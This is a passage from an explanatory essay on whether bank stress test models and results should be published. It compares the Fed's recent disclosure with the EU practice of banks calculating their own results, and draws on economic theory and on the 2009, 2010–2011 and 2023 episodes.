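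However, publishing results may cause some of this convergence even if the equations stay secret. Rhee and Dogra (2024), in *Stress tests and model monoculture*, study a regulator that must decide whether to reveal imperfect test results. In their theory, investors cannot tell sound banks from weak ones (adverse selection), so in a crisis they may refuse to fund any bank. Publishing results can restore their confidence, but because the test is imperfect, it labels some sound banks as risky.

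A sound bank will try to avoid being labeled risky. For example, it might have to choose between a standard portfolio that the regulator always recognizes as safe and an unusual one that is just as safe but that the regulator would wrongly call risky one time in five. The bank has good reason to choose the standard portfolio. If every bank does the same, the financial system becomes less diversified, even though no bank has chosen an unsafe asset.

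*Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017, preliminary version) also describes a timing problem for the regulator. Once banks have chosen their portfolios, publishing the results is always best, since it reassures investors and can no longer affect those choices. But banks that expect publication will already have chosen similar portfolios. A regulator that wants banks' portfolios to differ would therefore have to commit in advance to withholding the results in some circumstances.

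Rhee and Dogra find that the regulator should reveal everything when adverse selection is very severe or very mild, and nothing when it is moderate. Restoring confidence is probably worth the loss of portfolio diversity when adverse selection is severe. When it is mild, a bank that gets a bad label can probably still raise money, so it has less reason to conform. The finding is a problem for those who want to publish results and hide only the supervisory models, because banks can learn from the results which portfolios do well.

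Large US banks became more alike while most of the Fed's equations were secret. Bräuning and Fillat (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, found that the test led banks to adopt similarly diversified portfolios, partly by cutting back on loans that lose more under stress. This supports the fear that stress tests make banks alike, but it also shows that secrecy did not prevent it. Full publication might make the effect stronger, but the study could not test this because the Fed had not yet published its models in full.

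### Slower updating

Supervisory models have to change as banks invent new products. Barr's *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (2025) cites as its main precedent the published test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which their regulator never updated. Barr feared that public comment would make the Fed's test similarly rigid, and doubted that the Fed had enough staff to publish drafts, answer comments and run the test every year.

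The Fed must now answer comments on a material change before using it, so staff who noticed a serious weakness in March would probably have to wait until the following year's test to fix it. Once two-year averaging begins in 2028, that test would count for only half of a bank's result.

The old system was not especially quick either. As Barr acknowledged, the Fed already phased in material changes over two years. The new procedure also lets the Fed make smaller changes without seeking public comment. The Fed can still look for new dangers by running separate tests that do not affect capital requirements. While Barr was vice chair for supervision, the Fed used such tests to explore high inflation combined with a weak economy, and the failure of large nonbank financial firms.

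Some risks, though, require new equations and not just new scenarios. Flannery gave the example of a fast-growing type of loan. Few of the new loans will have defaulted yet, so an equation based on past defaults will make them look safer than they are. He suggested that the Fed could use its judgment to raise the projected losses on such loans. A bank could object in public comments, and the Fed would have little data to answer with. The comment process is therefore likely to cause the most trouble when a risk is new and there is little evidence about it.

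### Pressure toward lower capital

Banks have no more reason to report errors in their favor when commenting publicly than when appealing, and Barr said the comment process could be a "one-way ratchet". If the supervisory models contained ten errors that each raised a bank's requirement by 5 basis points and ten that each lowered it by the same amount, the errors would cancel out. If the bank reported only the first ten and the Fed corrected them, the requirement would end up 50 basis points too low, even though every correction was right.

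The Fed need not accept banks' comments, and it can look for the other ten errors itself. But it would have to look deliberately, because it cannot rely on the comments to be balanced.

Barr thought the shift toward lower capital had begun before any comments arrived. The October 2025 proposal included revised supervisory models for credit, market and operational risk. Higher projected capital ratios mean smaller buffers, and Barr said that applying these three models to the 2024 or 2025 test would have raised those ratios by about 100 basis points, or roughly $115 billion of capital.

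One revision he criticized removed regional differences in losses from the mortgage calculation, so the calculation missed the disproportionate damage that some areas can suffer. In others, the Fed assumed that banks could adjust their trading positions more quickly under stress, and that losses from failed systems, human error and outside events would not depend on the state of the economy.

The $115 billion measures only the effect of changing the equations. It excludes gaming, meaning any changes banks would make to their portfolios after seeing the equations. Barr complained that the Fed had not estimated those changes, even though it acknowledged that gaming would increase.

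The figure also leaves out the Fed's revised supervisory model for revenue, which the Fed said would largely offset the other three. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new calculation relied partly on the banking industry's own estimates of income and expenses, which banks would have a reason to make too optimistic.

The estimate is stronger evidence against the Fed's choice of equations than against publishing them, because the Fed could have made the same changes in secret or published stricter equations. In February 2026, Barr criticized further changes that made the test less severe. In March, he warned in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026) that three other proposals would lower bank capital when combined with the stress test changes.

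Barr also expected banks to reduce the cushion they hold above their requirements. Supporters of publication welcome this, but Barr saw it as a drawback because a cushion absorbs losses whatever the bank's reason for holding it. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to predictability itself: "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide" (quoted by Banking Dive). People who think the formal requirements are already high enough will worry much less about smaller cushions than those who think, as Barr does, that the test misses important risks.

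### Publication cannot be undone

The Fed cannot make an equation secret again once it has published it. Barr therefore thought the Fed should have asked whether to disclose the supervisory models before disclosing them. Instead, it released the documentation with the October 2025 proposal, so banks would already have had the equations even if the comments had persuaded the Board that disclosure was a mistake.

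This is a good reason for a regulator to move in stages, although the loss of secrecy need not be permanent. Barr acknowledged that a regulator could materially change its supervisory models and keep the new versions confidential. Banks could still infer something about the new equations from the old ones, but less reliably. Asking for comments before releasing the equations would also have had a drawback, because the public could have discussed disclosure in general but not whether these particular equations contained serious errors. The argument now has little force for the equations the Fed has released, but it still matters for regulators that have not published theirs.

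### Publishing losses on hypothetical loans

In 2019 the Fed tried to explain how its supervisory models worked without releasing them completely. It created portfolios of hypothetical loans that resembled banks' real loans, ran the portfolios through the models, and published the projected loss rates, starting with credit cards and corporate loans.

A bank can run the Fed's hypothetical loans through its own calculations. If the Fed projects a 6 percent loss and the bank projects 4 percent, the bank learns that the Fed would treat such loans more harshly. Outsiders can make the same comparison because it does not require banks' confidential data.

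The bank still does not know exactly why the two figures differ. But if two portfolios were the same except for borrowers' credit scores, the difference between their loss rates would show how much the score mattered. With enough such comparisons, a bank could work out much of the equation. The Fed limited this somewhat by not promising to list every variable it used. Flannery still called the release the "beginning of a slippery slope", because he saw no obvious point where disclosure should stop.

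Hypothetical portfolios might also encourage banks to hold the same loans. Leitner and Williams, writing for Duke University, argued that banks might treat the portfolios as benchmarks, because they would know how the Fed measured those loans and would be less certain about others. A local lender might therefore cut back on an unusual but sound type of loan. The Fed could reduce the problem by publishing a wider variety of portfolios, but this would also give banks more information about the equations.

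### Separating the test from capital requirements

Citing a 2024 paper by Tarullo, Barr proposed instead that the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements. The Fed would set each bank's buffer by ordinary regulation and use the stress test to look for weaknesses. It could then keep the equations secret, change them quickly and run several scenarios, while still publishing bank-level results. Barr argued that ending the automatic link to capital would also remove the legal case for public comment.

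Barr did not want this to reduce total capital in the banking system. He thought a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent would probably be enough for most of the tested banks, apart from the largest and most complex. Very large banks with big trading businesses would need more, perhaps through an extra requirement based on their trading risks. If the stress tests regularly showed that these requirements were too high or too low, the Fed could propose a new regulation and invite comments.

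A fixed 2.5 percent buffer would be less precise. A bank whose capital ratio falls by five percentage points in the test would have the same buffer as one whose ratio falls by three, and neither could reduce its required capital by making its loans safer in ways that the general rules do not measure. In exceptional cases, Barr would let the Fed order an individual bank to hold more capital, based on the test results and supervisors' judgment.

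Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute called the plan "poor policy and not consistent with the law", and said it would break the Fed's recent commitments to the public and a federal court, Banking Dive reported. The individual orders could also revive the banks' complaint about due process, because a bank that received one might reasonably ask to see the secret calculations behind it.

Under Barr's plan, a better result would no longer automatically lower a bank's capital requirement, which would remove the most direct reward for gaming the test. Banks would still have some reason to game it, because investors would see each bank's result and a poor one could hurt its share price.

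## Whether each bank's results should be public

Barr and Flannery would keep the supervisory models secret but publish each bank's results. Some economists doubt that even the results should be public. They argue that when a regulator names weak banks, those banks can lose help that would have kept them from failing, even if every published figure is correct.

US regulators already keep some of their judgments about named banks secret. Examiners give each bank a CAMELS score from 1 to 5 and share it only with the bank's top managers. The Philadelphia Fed's *Should regulators reveal information about banks* (2014) notes that the Fed also published less detail about its stress tests in 2011 than in 2009.

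### How correct information can do harm

Suppose two banks each need 7 units of capital to survive a recession. The recession will leave one bank with 12 units and the other with 4, but nobody knows which. If the banks agree beforehand to split their combined capital equally, each will have 8 and both will survive. If a regulator publishes test results showing which bank will be strong before they agree, that bank has no reason to share, and the other fails with 4.

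Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. People can insure each other against a loss only while they do not know who will suffer it. In the example, sharing also works only if the two banks have different luck and enough capital between them. If both ended up with 4 units, sharing would not save either bank.

Real banks share risk mainly by lending to each other. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed*, describe a typical arrangement in which banks hold deposits in one another and withdraw them when their own customers want cash. A bank that has just done badly in a public test may find no other bank willing to make such an arrangement with it.

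But secrecy can also stop banks from sharing risk, because in a crisis everyone may assume the worst about everyone else. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2013) work out how much a regulator should reveal when both dangers exist. In their theory, a bank suffers an extra loss, such as a run by its depositors, if its capital falls below a critical level. It can protect itself by selling its risky assets for a fixed price equal to what investors expect them to be worth.

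In normal times, the average bank is above the critical level, so investors will pay enough to protect any bank and the regulator should disclose nothing. In bad times, the average falls below that level. Suppose five banks each need 7 units, and the regulator's test shows that their assets are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, an average of 6. Investors know these five values, but at first neither they nor the banks know which bank has which.

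| What the regulator publishes | What investors will pay | Banks that reach 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 for any bank's assets | 2 |
| Every bank's value | Each bank's own value | 2 |
| A pass for the banks with 10, 8, 6 and 4, and a fail for the bank with 2 | 7 for the assets of a bank that passes | 4 |

If the regulator publishes nothing, selling assets for 6 protects no bank, so the banks keep their assets and only the two strongest survive. Full disclosure saves the same two. The pass mark saves two more because the passing group includes just enough strong banks to raise its average to 7. Investors pay 7 for assets worth 7 on average, so they are not cheated.

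This works only if the strong banks do not know how strong they are, because a bank that knows its assets are worth 10 will not sell them for 7. Goldstein and Leitner find that when banks know their own condition, the regulator generally has to reveal more by sorting them into several groups. They also find that revealing everything is sometimes the best policy if the regulator cannot assign grades at random and must not leave a strong bank worse off than a weaker one. Large banks know a lot about their own loans, so the case for secrecy is weaker in practice than the two-bank example suggests.

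### Overreaction and other costs

Goldstein and Sapra also worry that creditors will give a published result too much weight. A creditor deciding whether to keep money in a bank cares about the bank's health, but also about whether other creditors will leave. A public result is useful for judging both, because everyone else has seen it too. In a 2002 theory by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, the weight that a creditor gives to its own private information is

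*own precision × (1 − r) / [own precision × (1 − r) + public precision]*

where *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the creditor cares about what others do. Suppose the private and public information are equally precise. A creditor who cares only about the bank's health (*r* = 0) gives each a weight of one half. If *r* is 0.5, the weight on private information falls to one third. An error in the published result therefore does more damage than its precision alone would suggest.

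Evidence from Argentina supports this. In April 1998, the country's public credit registry announced that it would start publishing lenders' assessments of 540,000 small borrowers. Lenders who already had negative private information about a borrower learned nothing new, but they cut their lending anyway, apparently because they expected other lenders to cut theirs once the information was public. Goldstein and Sapra conclude that regulators should publish only results they have checked thoroughly, especially for banks that depend on many small, short-term creditors.

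Publishing each bank's results can also change how its managers lend. A manager who worries about the next result may choose loans that look good early over loans that would earn more in the long run. Managers would have less reason to do this if the regulator published only sector-wide totals, because a single bank could do little to change them.

The last drawback is that publishing results may make share prices less useful to the regulator. Bank supervisors watch these prices because investors back their opinions of a bank with their own money. If the Fed publishes something that investors could have found out by research, they have less reason to do the research. This is not a problem when the Fed publishes facts that investors could not have discovered for themselves.

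Goldstein and Sapra therefore prefer publishing sector totals in many circumstances. Yet they support disclosure overall, because it promotes financial stability and makes regulators accountable. A regulator that must publish its results cannot quietly be lenient with a failing bank. If bank-level results are published, they want the regulator to add details of each bank's risks, so that investors can do their own calculations, and to explain how it will deal with any bad news.

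The advice to publish only precise results is open to dispute. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, considers a regulator that needs banks to report honestly. If results are kept secret, the regulator has to reward honesty by treating banks leniently, which has its own drawbacks. The paper predicts that disclosure is best when the regulator's model is relatively inaccurate.

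### The test of 2009

People who feared the effects of naming weak banks could point to a precedent from 1932. Early that year, after thousands of US bank failures, a new government agency began lending to troubled banks, and failures slowed for a time. In July, a law required the agency to report its borrowers by name, and Congress soon released the names. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests* recounts that banks then became reluctant to borrow, and a bigger wave of runs and failures followed.

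US regulators faced a similar danger in the spring of 2009, when they had to decide how much to reveal about 19 large banks. Two weeks before the results came out, Keith Hennessey, a former White House economic adviser, favored releasing them in *Should bank stress test results be public* (Hennessey, 2009). He saw a small chance of a panic and a much larger chance that investors would be somewhat better informed and no run would occur.

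Hennessey also doubted that the regulators could control the information. They were giving the banks their results privately and asking them to stay silent for ten days. Economic theory suggests why such silence is hard to maintain. If banks are free to speak, the strongest benefits from announcing its result. Investors then think less of the banks that have said nothing, so the next strongest announces its result too, and eventually only the weakest are silent. Moreno and Takalo (2024), in *Stress tests and efficient stable banking*, point out that regulators may be unable to hide bad results for the same reason, once investors know that the results exist.

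On 7 May the regulators published the results for every bank. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, $75 billion in total, of which Bank of America needed $33.9 billion. Analysts had expected a total of $100 billion to $200 billion. No panic followed. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) report in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* that the ten banks and several others raised $100 billion in common equity.

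In February 2009, the Treasury promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise enough from investors, so creditors who read in May that a bank was short of capital knew where the missing capital would come from. Only one bank, later renamed Ally Financial, needed the Treasury's help. The 1932 disclosures came with no such promise, and they discouraged banks from using the help that was available. The 2009 tests are therefore good evidence for publishing each bank's results with a credible rescue plan, but much weaker evidence for publishing them without one.

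### What share prices showed in 2009

Economists have tried to measure how much investors learned from the results with event studies, which look for unusual price movements around an announcement. They first estimate how a bank's shares normally move with the market, and then calculate

*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)*

where *a* is the shares' usual drift and *b* is their sensitivity to the market. If *a* is zero, *b* is 1.2, the market rises by 2 percent and the bank's shares rise by 5 percent, the abnormal return is 5 − 2.4, or 2.6 percent.

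Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, applied this method to the 2009 test. Details are in an earlier version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010). The researchers studied the 18 tested banks with publicly traded shares and estimated normal movements from the year before the crisis. The table shows average abnormal returns over three trading days around each announcement. It separates banks that needed capital from those that did not, although regulators did not name the banks in need until May.

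| Announcement in 2009 | Nine banks that needed capital | Nine banks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Test announced, 9–11 February | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Purpose and rescue terms explained, 23–25 February | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Method published, 23–27 April | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Results published, 6–8 May | +12.8% | +3.1% |

Bank shares moved most ten weeks before the results were published. In late February, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke indicated that the government would not use the test to nationalize banks, and the Treasury explained its terms for providing capital. This news mattered mainly to banks that were likely to need capital, and their shares jumped while other banks' shares barely moved. Investors had evidently already worked out which banks were weak.

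Investors had not worked out how weak the weak banks were. Morgan and colleagues used each bank's February jump as a measure of how much capital investors expected it to need. After allowing for this, they found that banks with larger shortfalls had worse returns in May. The weak banks' shares rose on average, probably because their shortfalls were smaller than investors had feared. The cost of insuring their bonds against default also fell by 59 basis points relative to the cost for stronger banks.

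The finding about shortfall size rests on only 18 banks and depends on the February jump being a good measure of expectations. Without adjusting for that jump, the size of a bank's shortfall explained almost none of the difference in returns. The study is stronger evidence that the whole program reassured investors than that the published figures alone did.

### Later results in Europe and the United States

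Investors had more to learn from Europe's 2011 test, even though critics did not find the European tests of 2010 and 2011 credible. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as information producers*, studied how share prices reacted to the results of 90 banks. Regulators released about 3,400 figures for each bank. The study found that investors had not anticipated the results and that the test produced valuable information. Banks' holdings of government bonds seemed to affect the reaction when considered alone, but the effect was not statistically significant after Petrella and Resti controlled for other factors. Investors may already have known which banks held the most worrying bonds, because Europe was in the middle of a government debt crisis.

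Averaging banks' share price movements can hide what investors learn from later tests. Suppose one bank's shares rise by 3 percent on its result and another's fall by 3 percent. The average movement is zero, although investors learned something from both results. Flannery and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the movements regardless of direction, which gives 3 percent in this example.

One study examined nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Fed published stress test information, and compared the tested banks with large banks outside the test. On most of the dates, the tested banks' shares moved significantly more than usual. Their trading volume was more than 1 percent above its expected level on a typical date. The movements were larger for banks that were riskier or had more debt. The cost of insuring tested banks' bonds moved too, by more than 4 percent relative to an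 index, but this was statistically significant only in 2009.

Flannery and colleagues also looked for the harms that Goldstein and Sapra feared. The number of analysts following tested banks did not fall, and their earnings forecasts did not become less accurate. Tested banks also did not reduce their borrowing from or lending to other banks, as they might have if the Hirshleifer effect were strong. But banks can share risk in other ways, and a study of interbank loans would not detect a decline in those.

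The same study found no significant change in the mix of loans at tested banks. This seems to conflict with Bräuning and Fillat's finding that stress tests made banks' portfolios more alike. But Flannery and colleagues had data only on broad categories of lending, so they would have missed a bank that replaced one kind of corporate loan with another.

Credit ratings provide evidence that does not depend on share prices. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* compares the ratings that different agencies gave the same banks around tests from 2009 to 2019. The agencies disagreed less after the Fed published US results. This may be because they understood the banks better, or because they were all relying on the same official figures.

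### What a price reaction says about accuracy

A stress test can move a bank's share price by revealing a real risk or by changing how investors expect the Fed to treat the bank. If the Fed mistakenly adds $1 billion to a bank's projected loss, the bank is no riskier than before, but its capital requirement rises and it may have to cut its dividend. Its shares then fall, and a researcher running an event study would count the fall as evidence that the test was informative.

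Flannery and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at banks outside the test. The Fed chose which banks to test by size, so if investors cared only about regulation, the shares of the larger untested banks should have reacted most. But size made no significant difference. The strongest reactions were in shares that usually moved with those of the tested banks, which suggests that investors were learning about the condition of the industry.

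A higher dividend benefits shareholders but can hurt bondholders, because it takes money out of the bank that could have absorbed losses. If a good test result also raises the value of the bank's bonds, the prospect of dividends cannot easily explain that rise. In *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, Guerrieri and Modugno (2021; journal version 2024) compared how different asset prices reacted to US results, and found that investors valued the results both as a guide to future payouts and as a signal of banks' resilience.

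Even this shows only that investors believed the test was informative about resilience, and they could all be wrong. Nor does a lack of price reaction show that the test was inaccurate, because prices would not react to even a perfectly accurate result if investors had already predicted it. To judge accuracy directly, a researcher would have to compare the Fed's projected losses with banks' actual losses in a recession that resembled the scenario, and such recessions are rare.

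Event studies also cannot show whether disclosure does more good than harm. As Goldstein and Leitner note, governments often combine disclosure with other interventions, as in 2009. And a study of prices over three days provides little evidence about whether banks will share less risk or make different loans over the following years.

### Calm years and missed risks

Apart from the 2009 results, almost all those that Flannery and colleagues studied came out when banks were doing fairly well and few failed. The researchers acknowledge that publication might have different effects in worse conditions. If banks can rely on each other in good times anyway, a study of good times will not show what happens when one of them suddenly looks unsafe.

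According to several theories, regulators should publish bank-level results in bad times and withhold them in good times. Goldstein and Sapra describe one such theory, a model of bank runs by Matthieu Bouvard, Pierre Chaigneau and Adolfo de Motta. In good times, creditors trust banks in general, so publishing a bad result can cause a run. In bad times, creditors may run from every bank unless they can tell which ones are sound.

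If a regulator publishes results only in bad times, investors will take publication as a sign of crisis, so the regulator may stay silent just when disclosure would help most. In June 2020, during the Covid recession, the Fed planned to withhold individual banks' results from an extra analysis of the pandemic's effects. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti warned in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would weaken the credibility of the stress tests and risk financial instability. Publishing every year avoids the problem, because investors then can't infer anything about the state of the economy from the decision to publish.

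Publishing results regularly does not help if the test leaves out the risk that matters. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all failed between March and May 2023, after a sharp rise in interest rates, and none was in the Fed's stress test. Silicon Valley Bank had grown too recently to be included, while the other two had no holding company for the Fed to test.

Silicon Valley Bank bought many long-term bonds when interest rates were low. The bonds lost value as rates rose, but the bank recorded most of them at their original cost, so those losses did not reduce its reported capital. The Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that long-term rates would fall, which would raise the value of such bonds. If the Fed had tested the bank under either scenario and published the results, they would probably have understated its main risk and might have reassured depositors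 who had good reason to worry.

Goldstein and Sapra cite an earlier example, the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, as a case for more disclosure, because rising interest rates had made many lenders insolvent while their accounts still showed mortgages at their original values. In 2023, though, Silicon Valley Bank's annual accounts did give the market value of its bonds, so a careful reader could work out that its losses on them were almost as large as its equity. Most depositors reacted only on 9 March, the day after the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital.

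Moreno and Takalo cite that announcement as an example of bad news causing a panic. The bank's managers revealed a need for capital, as regulators had in 2009, but no government had promised to supply it if investors refused. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

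## The European practice of publishing the method and letting banks calculate

A regulator can publish each bank's results without calculating them itself. In the European Union, large banks estimate their losses with their own models, following a method that the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, publishes months in advance. Supervisors challenge the figures before the EBA releases them. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises large banks in countries that use the euro, and national authorities supervise those elsewhere in the EU.

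| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who calculates | The Fed | The banks, within limits set by the EBA |
| Equations | Public under the Fed's new rules | Mostly private to each bank or supervisor |
| Data on each bank's loans | Mostly confidential | Published in detail |
| Effect on required capital | A published formula | A supervisor's judgment, partly explained |

Outsiders cannot repeat the whole calculation in either system, because they lack the banks' data in the United States and the equations in Europe.

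### How the EBA limits the banks' estimates

A bank first works out how the scenario would affect its borrowers. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reviewed the 2018 test in *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019). It gives the example of consumer loans, for which a bank should estimate how defaults respond to economic growth, household spending, unemployment and interest rates.

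Most of these banks follow accounting rules that require them to set money aside before borrowers default. For a healthy loan, a bank covers expected losses over the next 12 months. If the risk rises significantly, it must cover expected losses over the loan's life. Suppose the scenario pushes €100 million of loans into this riskier group, and their expected loss is 0.5 percent over a year but 4 percent over their lifetime. The bank's provision rises from €0.5 million to €4 million, even though every borrower is still paying.

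Banks have an obvious reason to make optimistic estimates, so the EBA sets caps on income and floors under costs and losses. The EBA's *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), the June draft of the method for the next test, includes these limits for the adverse scenario:

- Defaulted loans cannot recover during the three years of the test.
- Net interest income cannot rise above its 2026 level.
- Administrative costs cannot fall below their 2026 level, apart from approved adjustments for one-off costs.
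- Income from trading on behalf of clients cannot exceed 80 percent of its average over the past three years.
- Between two and five of a bank's most vulnerable large trading partners default.

These limits can only worsen a bank's projected results. If a bank's average client trading income was €100 million and its own model projects €95 million, the bank must enter €80 million. If its model projects €60 million, it enters €60 million.

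The EBA leaves banks almost no choice on some items. Banks must use prescribed figures for losses on government debt and for growth in fee income, and prescribed formulas for interest margins. They must also assume that their business stays the same throughout the test, with each maturing loan replaced by a similar one.

A bank without a suitable model for its loan losses is expected to use ECB benchmarks, which come from a supervisory model. Supervisors can also use them to challenge a bank whose own estimates look too low. The ECB gives banks the benchmark results for each country and type of loan, but not the model's coefficients. A bank might learn the benchmark loss rate for its Spanish business loans in one scenario, but not how much of it comes from unemployment and how much from interest rates, so it would struggle to predict the rate in the next scenario.

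The auditors reported that the EBA thought more openness about the benchmarks could make gaming easier. The Fed made the same argument for secrecy in 2019. The auditors replied that banks could game every part of the process anyway.

### One cycle, from draft method to results

The 2025 test took just over a year from the first draft of its method to the publication of its results. Hungary's central bank published the EBA's timetable for the later stages (MNB, 2024).

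- July 2024: the EBA published a draft method, which it discussed with the banks.
- November 2024: it published the final method, with templates and guidance that needed only minor changes.
- January 2025: it published the scenarios, and banks began calculating from their balance sheets of 31 December 2024.
- End of April: banks submitted their first results, which supervisors checked and challenged.
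- Early June and early July: banks submitted second and final versions.
- 1 August: the EBA published the results.

Banks knew the method before the balance sheet date but saw the scenario only after it, as under the Fed's new calendar. They then had about three months before their first submission, so they could see how different modeling assumptions would change their results before choosing which assumptions to use.

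The test covered 64 banks from 17 countries, with 75 percent of the EU banking sector's assets. In the adverse scenario, political tensions worsened, tariffs and other barriers divided world trade, and supply shocks persisted. The *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (EBA, 2025) reported losses of €547 billion and a fall of 370 basis points in the banks' combined CET1 ratio, to about 12 percent. They also showed that every bank stayed above its own CET1 requirement, excluding buffers, although one breached a separate limit on total borrowing.

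The fall was smaller than in the 2023 test, even though the scenario was about as severe, because banks started with higher profits and strong income offset more of the losses. The losses themselves were €80 billion higher than in 2023 in the ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025), which also covers some smaller banks. Because income matters so much to the results, it helps explain why the EBA has taken over much of the income calculation from banks.

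For the 2027 test, the EBA published its draft method on 11 June 2026, earlier than in previous rounds, and has since released the final version. Banks will start from their balance sheets of 31 December 2026. The EBA will publish the scenarios in January 2027 and plans to publish the results by the end of July.

The EBA (2026) expects 63 banks to take part, 47 of them from the euro area. It has cut the number of figures it requests by 55 percent, mainly by reusing data that banks already report to supervisors. Banks will estimate their losses from climate risks for the first time, but these estimates will not affect the main results.

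### Results without a pass mark

The EBA publishes each bank's results in a common format, along with detailed figures on the bank's loans, income and capital. It has set no pass mark since 2016. In the 2014 test, a bank needed a CET1 ratio of at least 5.5 percent in the adverse scenario, and any bank that fell short had to explain how it would raise the missing capital.

The test has no pass mark, so a weak result leads to a discussion between the bank and its supervisor. The supervisor uses the result in its annual review of the bank and sets capital guidance, the extra capital it expects the bank to hold above its binding requirements. A bank that falls below its guidance faces closer supervision but no automatic limits on its dividends.

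The ECB explains only part of how it gets from the result to the guidance. It sorts banks into four groups by how far their CET1 ratios fall, and publishes a range of guidance for each group. Supervisors then choose a figure for each bank, taking account of its circumstances, but the ECB does not publish it. If two banks' ratios each fall by four percentage points, an investor can see that they belong in the same group but not whether they received the same guidance.

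This is fairly close to Barr's plan for the United States, and it gives supervisors room to correct for a misleading result.

But investors also learn less from the results. Andrea Enria, then the EBA's chair, said in 2018 that the results had limited value, however much data the EBA published, because of "the decoupling of stress test results and supervisory actions". Investors could see the test in detail, but the supervisory decision that followed was largely private.

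### How the first European tests lost credibility

The EBA's predecessor, a committee of national supervisors, published results for 91 banks in July 2010. Only seven failed, and together they needed €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an €85 billion international rescue, with up to €35 billion set aside for its banks.

The 2010 test was also too lenient on government debt. It applied losses to the government bonds that banks held for trading, but not to the much larger amount they planned to keep until repayment. Because the test mostly assumed that Greece would repay its debt, it was of little use to investors who feared a default.

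The new EBA ran a stricter test in 2011 and released far more data, including each bank's holdings of different governments' debt. Investors who did not believe an official assumption could now substitute their own. Suppose a bank finishes the test with €20 billion of capital and €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10 percent. It holds €10 billion of one government's bonds, on which the test assumes no loss. An analyst who expects a 40 percent loss can subtract €4 billion from the bank's capital, which lowers the ratio to about 8 percent.

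This was an improvement, and share price reactions to the 2011 results suggested that investors had learned something. But it did not save the test's reputation. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, finished the adverse scenario with a core capital ratio of 10.4 percent, more than twice the 5 percent pass mark. Within three months it needed a rescue, in which Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank for €4 billion and three governments agreed to guarantee its borrowing.

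Dexia relied heavily on short-term loans from other institutions, which cut their lending as they worried about its government bonds. The published data could help investors estimate its losses on those bonds, but the test did not assess whether Dexia could survive if its lenders stopped lending. The EBA's tests still focus on capital, although the ECB ran a separate test of banks' access to cash in 2019.

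Ireland's central bank tried to restore trust by hiring BlackRock, an American investment company, to review the banks' loans and estimate the losses. In March 2011 the central bank published detailed loss estimates and told four banks to raise €24 billion. Outsiders could compare the estimates with their own instead of relying on the banks' word. As in the US test of 2009, though, public money was available to cover the shortfall.

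### What investors and banks gain

The European design's greatest strength is that outsiders can change the assumptions, as in the government bond example. They can also compare banks' exposures to a particular country or industry and apply their own loss rates.

Banks may also learn more by calculating the results themselves than by receiving them from a regulator, because they have to collect good data and work out how their own customers would cope with a recession. The design should reduce model monoculture too, although this protection weakens as the EBA prescribes more formulas and benchmarks.

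It is hard to know how much skill banks gain. Danièle Nouy, who led the ECB's banking supervision until 2018, said that year that the test took a lot of supervisors' resources and produced too few new insights. She had found an earlier test more useful when supervisors combined it with a thorough check of banks' asset values.

### When banks choose the models that judge them

Suppose two banks hold identical €50 billion loan portfolios and, when a borrower defaults, lose 40 percent of what the borrower owes. Unemployment rises by four percentage points in the scenario. The first bank estimates that each point of unemployment adds one percentage point to the default rate, while the second estimates half a point.

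The first bank projects an extra loss of 0.04 × 0.40 × €50 billion, or €800 million, and the second projects €400 million. If each has €40 billion of risk-weighted assets, this choice alone creates a gap of one percentage point between their capital ratios, before tax.

The Fed would give both portfolios the same projected loss. In Europe, a supervisor has to notice the difference and decide whether it is justified. The second bank might have more reliable customers, or it might have picked the years of data that made its loans look safest. Fed economists Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs found signs that European banks had changed their models in ways that lowered their projected losses.

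The Court of Auditors found that supervisors were poorly placed to catch this in the 2018 test. They challenged banks' models when the figures looked implausible, but did not examine the models in depth on site. The EBA had the equivalent of about seven full-time staff for the whole test, while a large bank could submit up to 900,000 figures. It relied on national supervisors and the ECB to check the banks' work, and its manual for these checks was not binding. It asked those authorities to assess how well they had followed the manual, but none sent an assessment.

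The EBA ran automatic checks for figures far from those of other banks. But a weak bank, whose losses should stand out, will pass such a check if it reports ordinary losses.

Nobody knew how much the caps and floors affected the results either, because neither the EBA nor the supervisors systematically collected banks' results without them. If the limits determined most of a bank's result, its choice of model hardly mattered and the test revealed little about the bank's own judgment, but if they determined only a small part, the bank's optimism could have a large effect.

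The auditors also blamed the way the EBA makes decisions. Representatives of national supervisors hold the votes on its main board, and they may want their own countries' banks to look strong. In December 2016, a large majority of the board rejected a test in which supervisors would do the calculations. In the 2016 test, the board let one large bank depart from the method in a way that benefited the bank, despite EBA staff's concerns.

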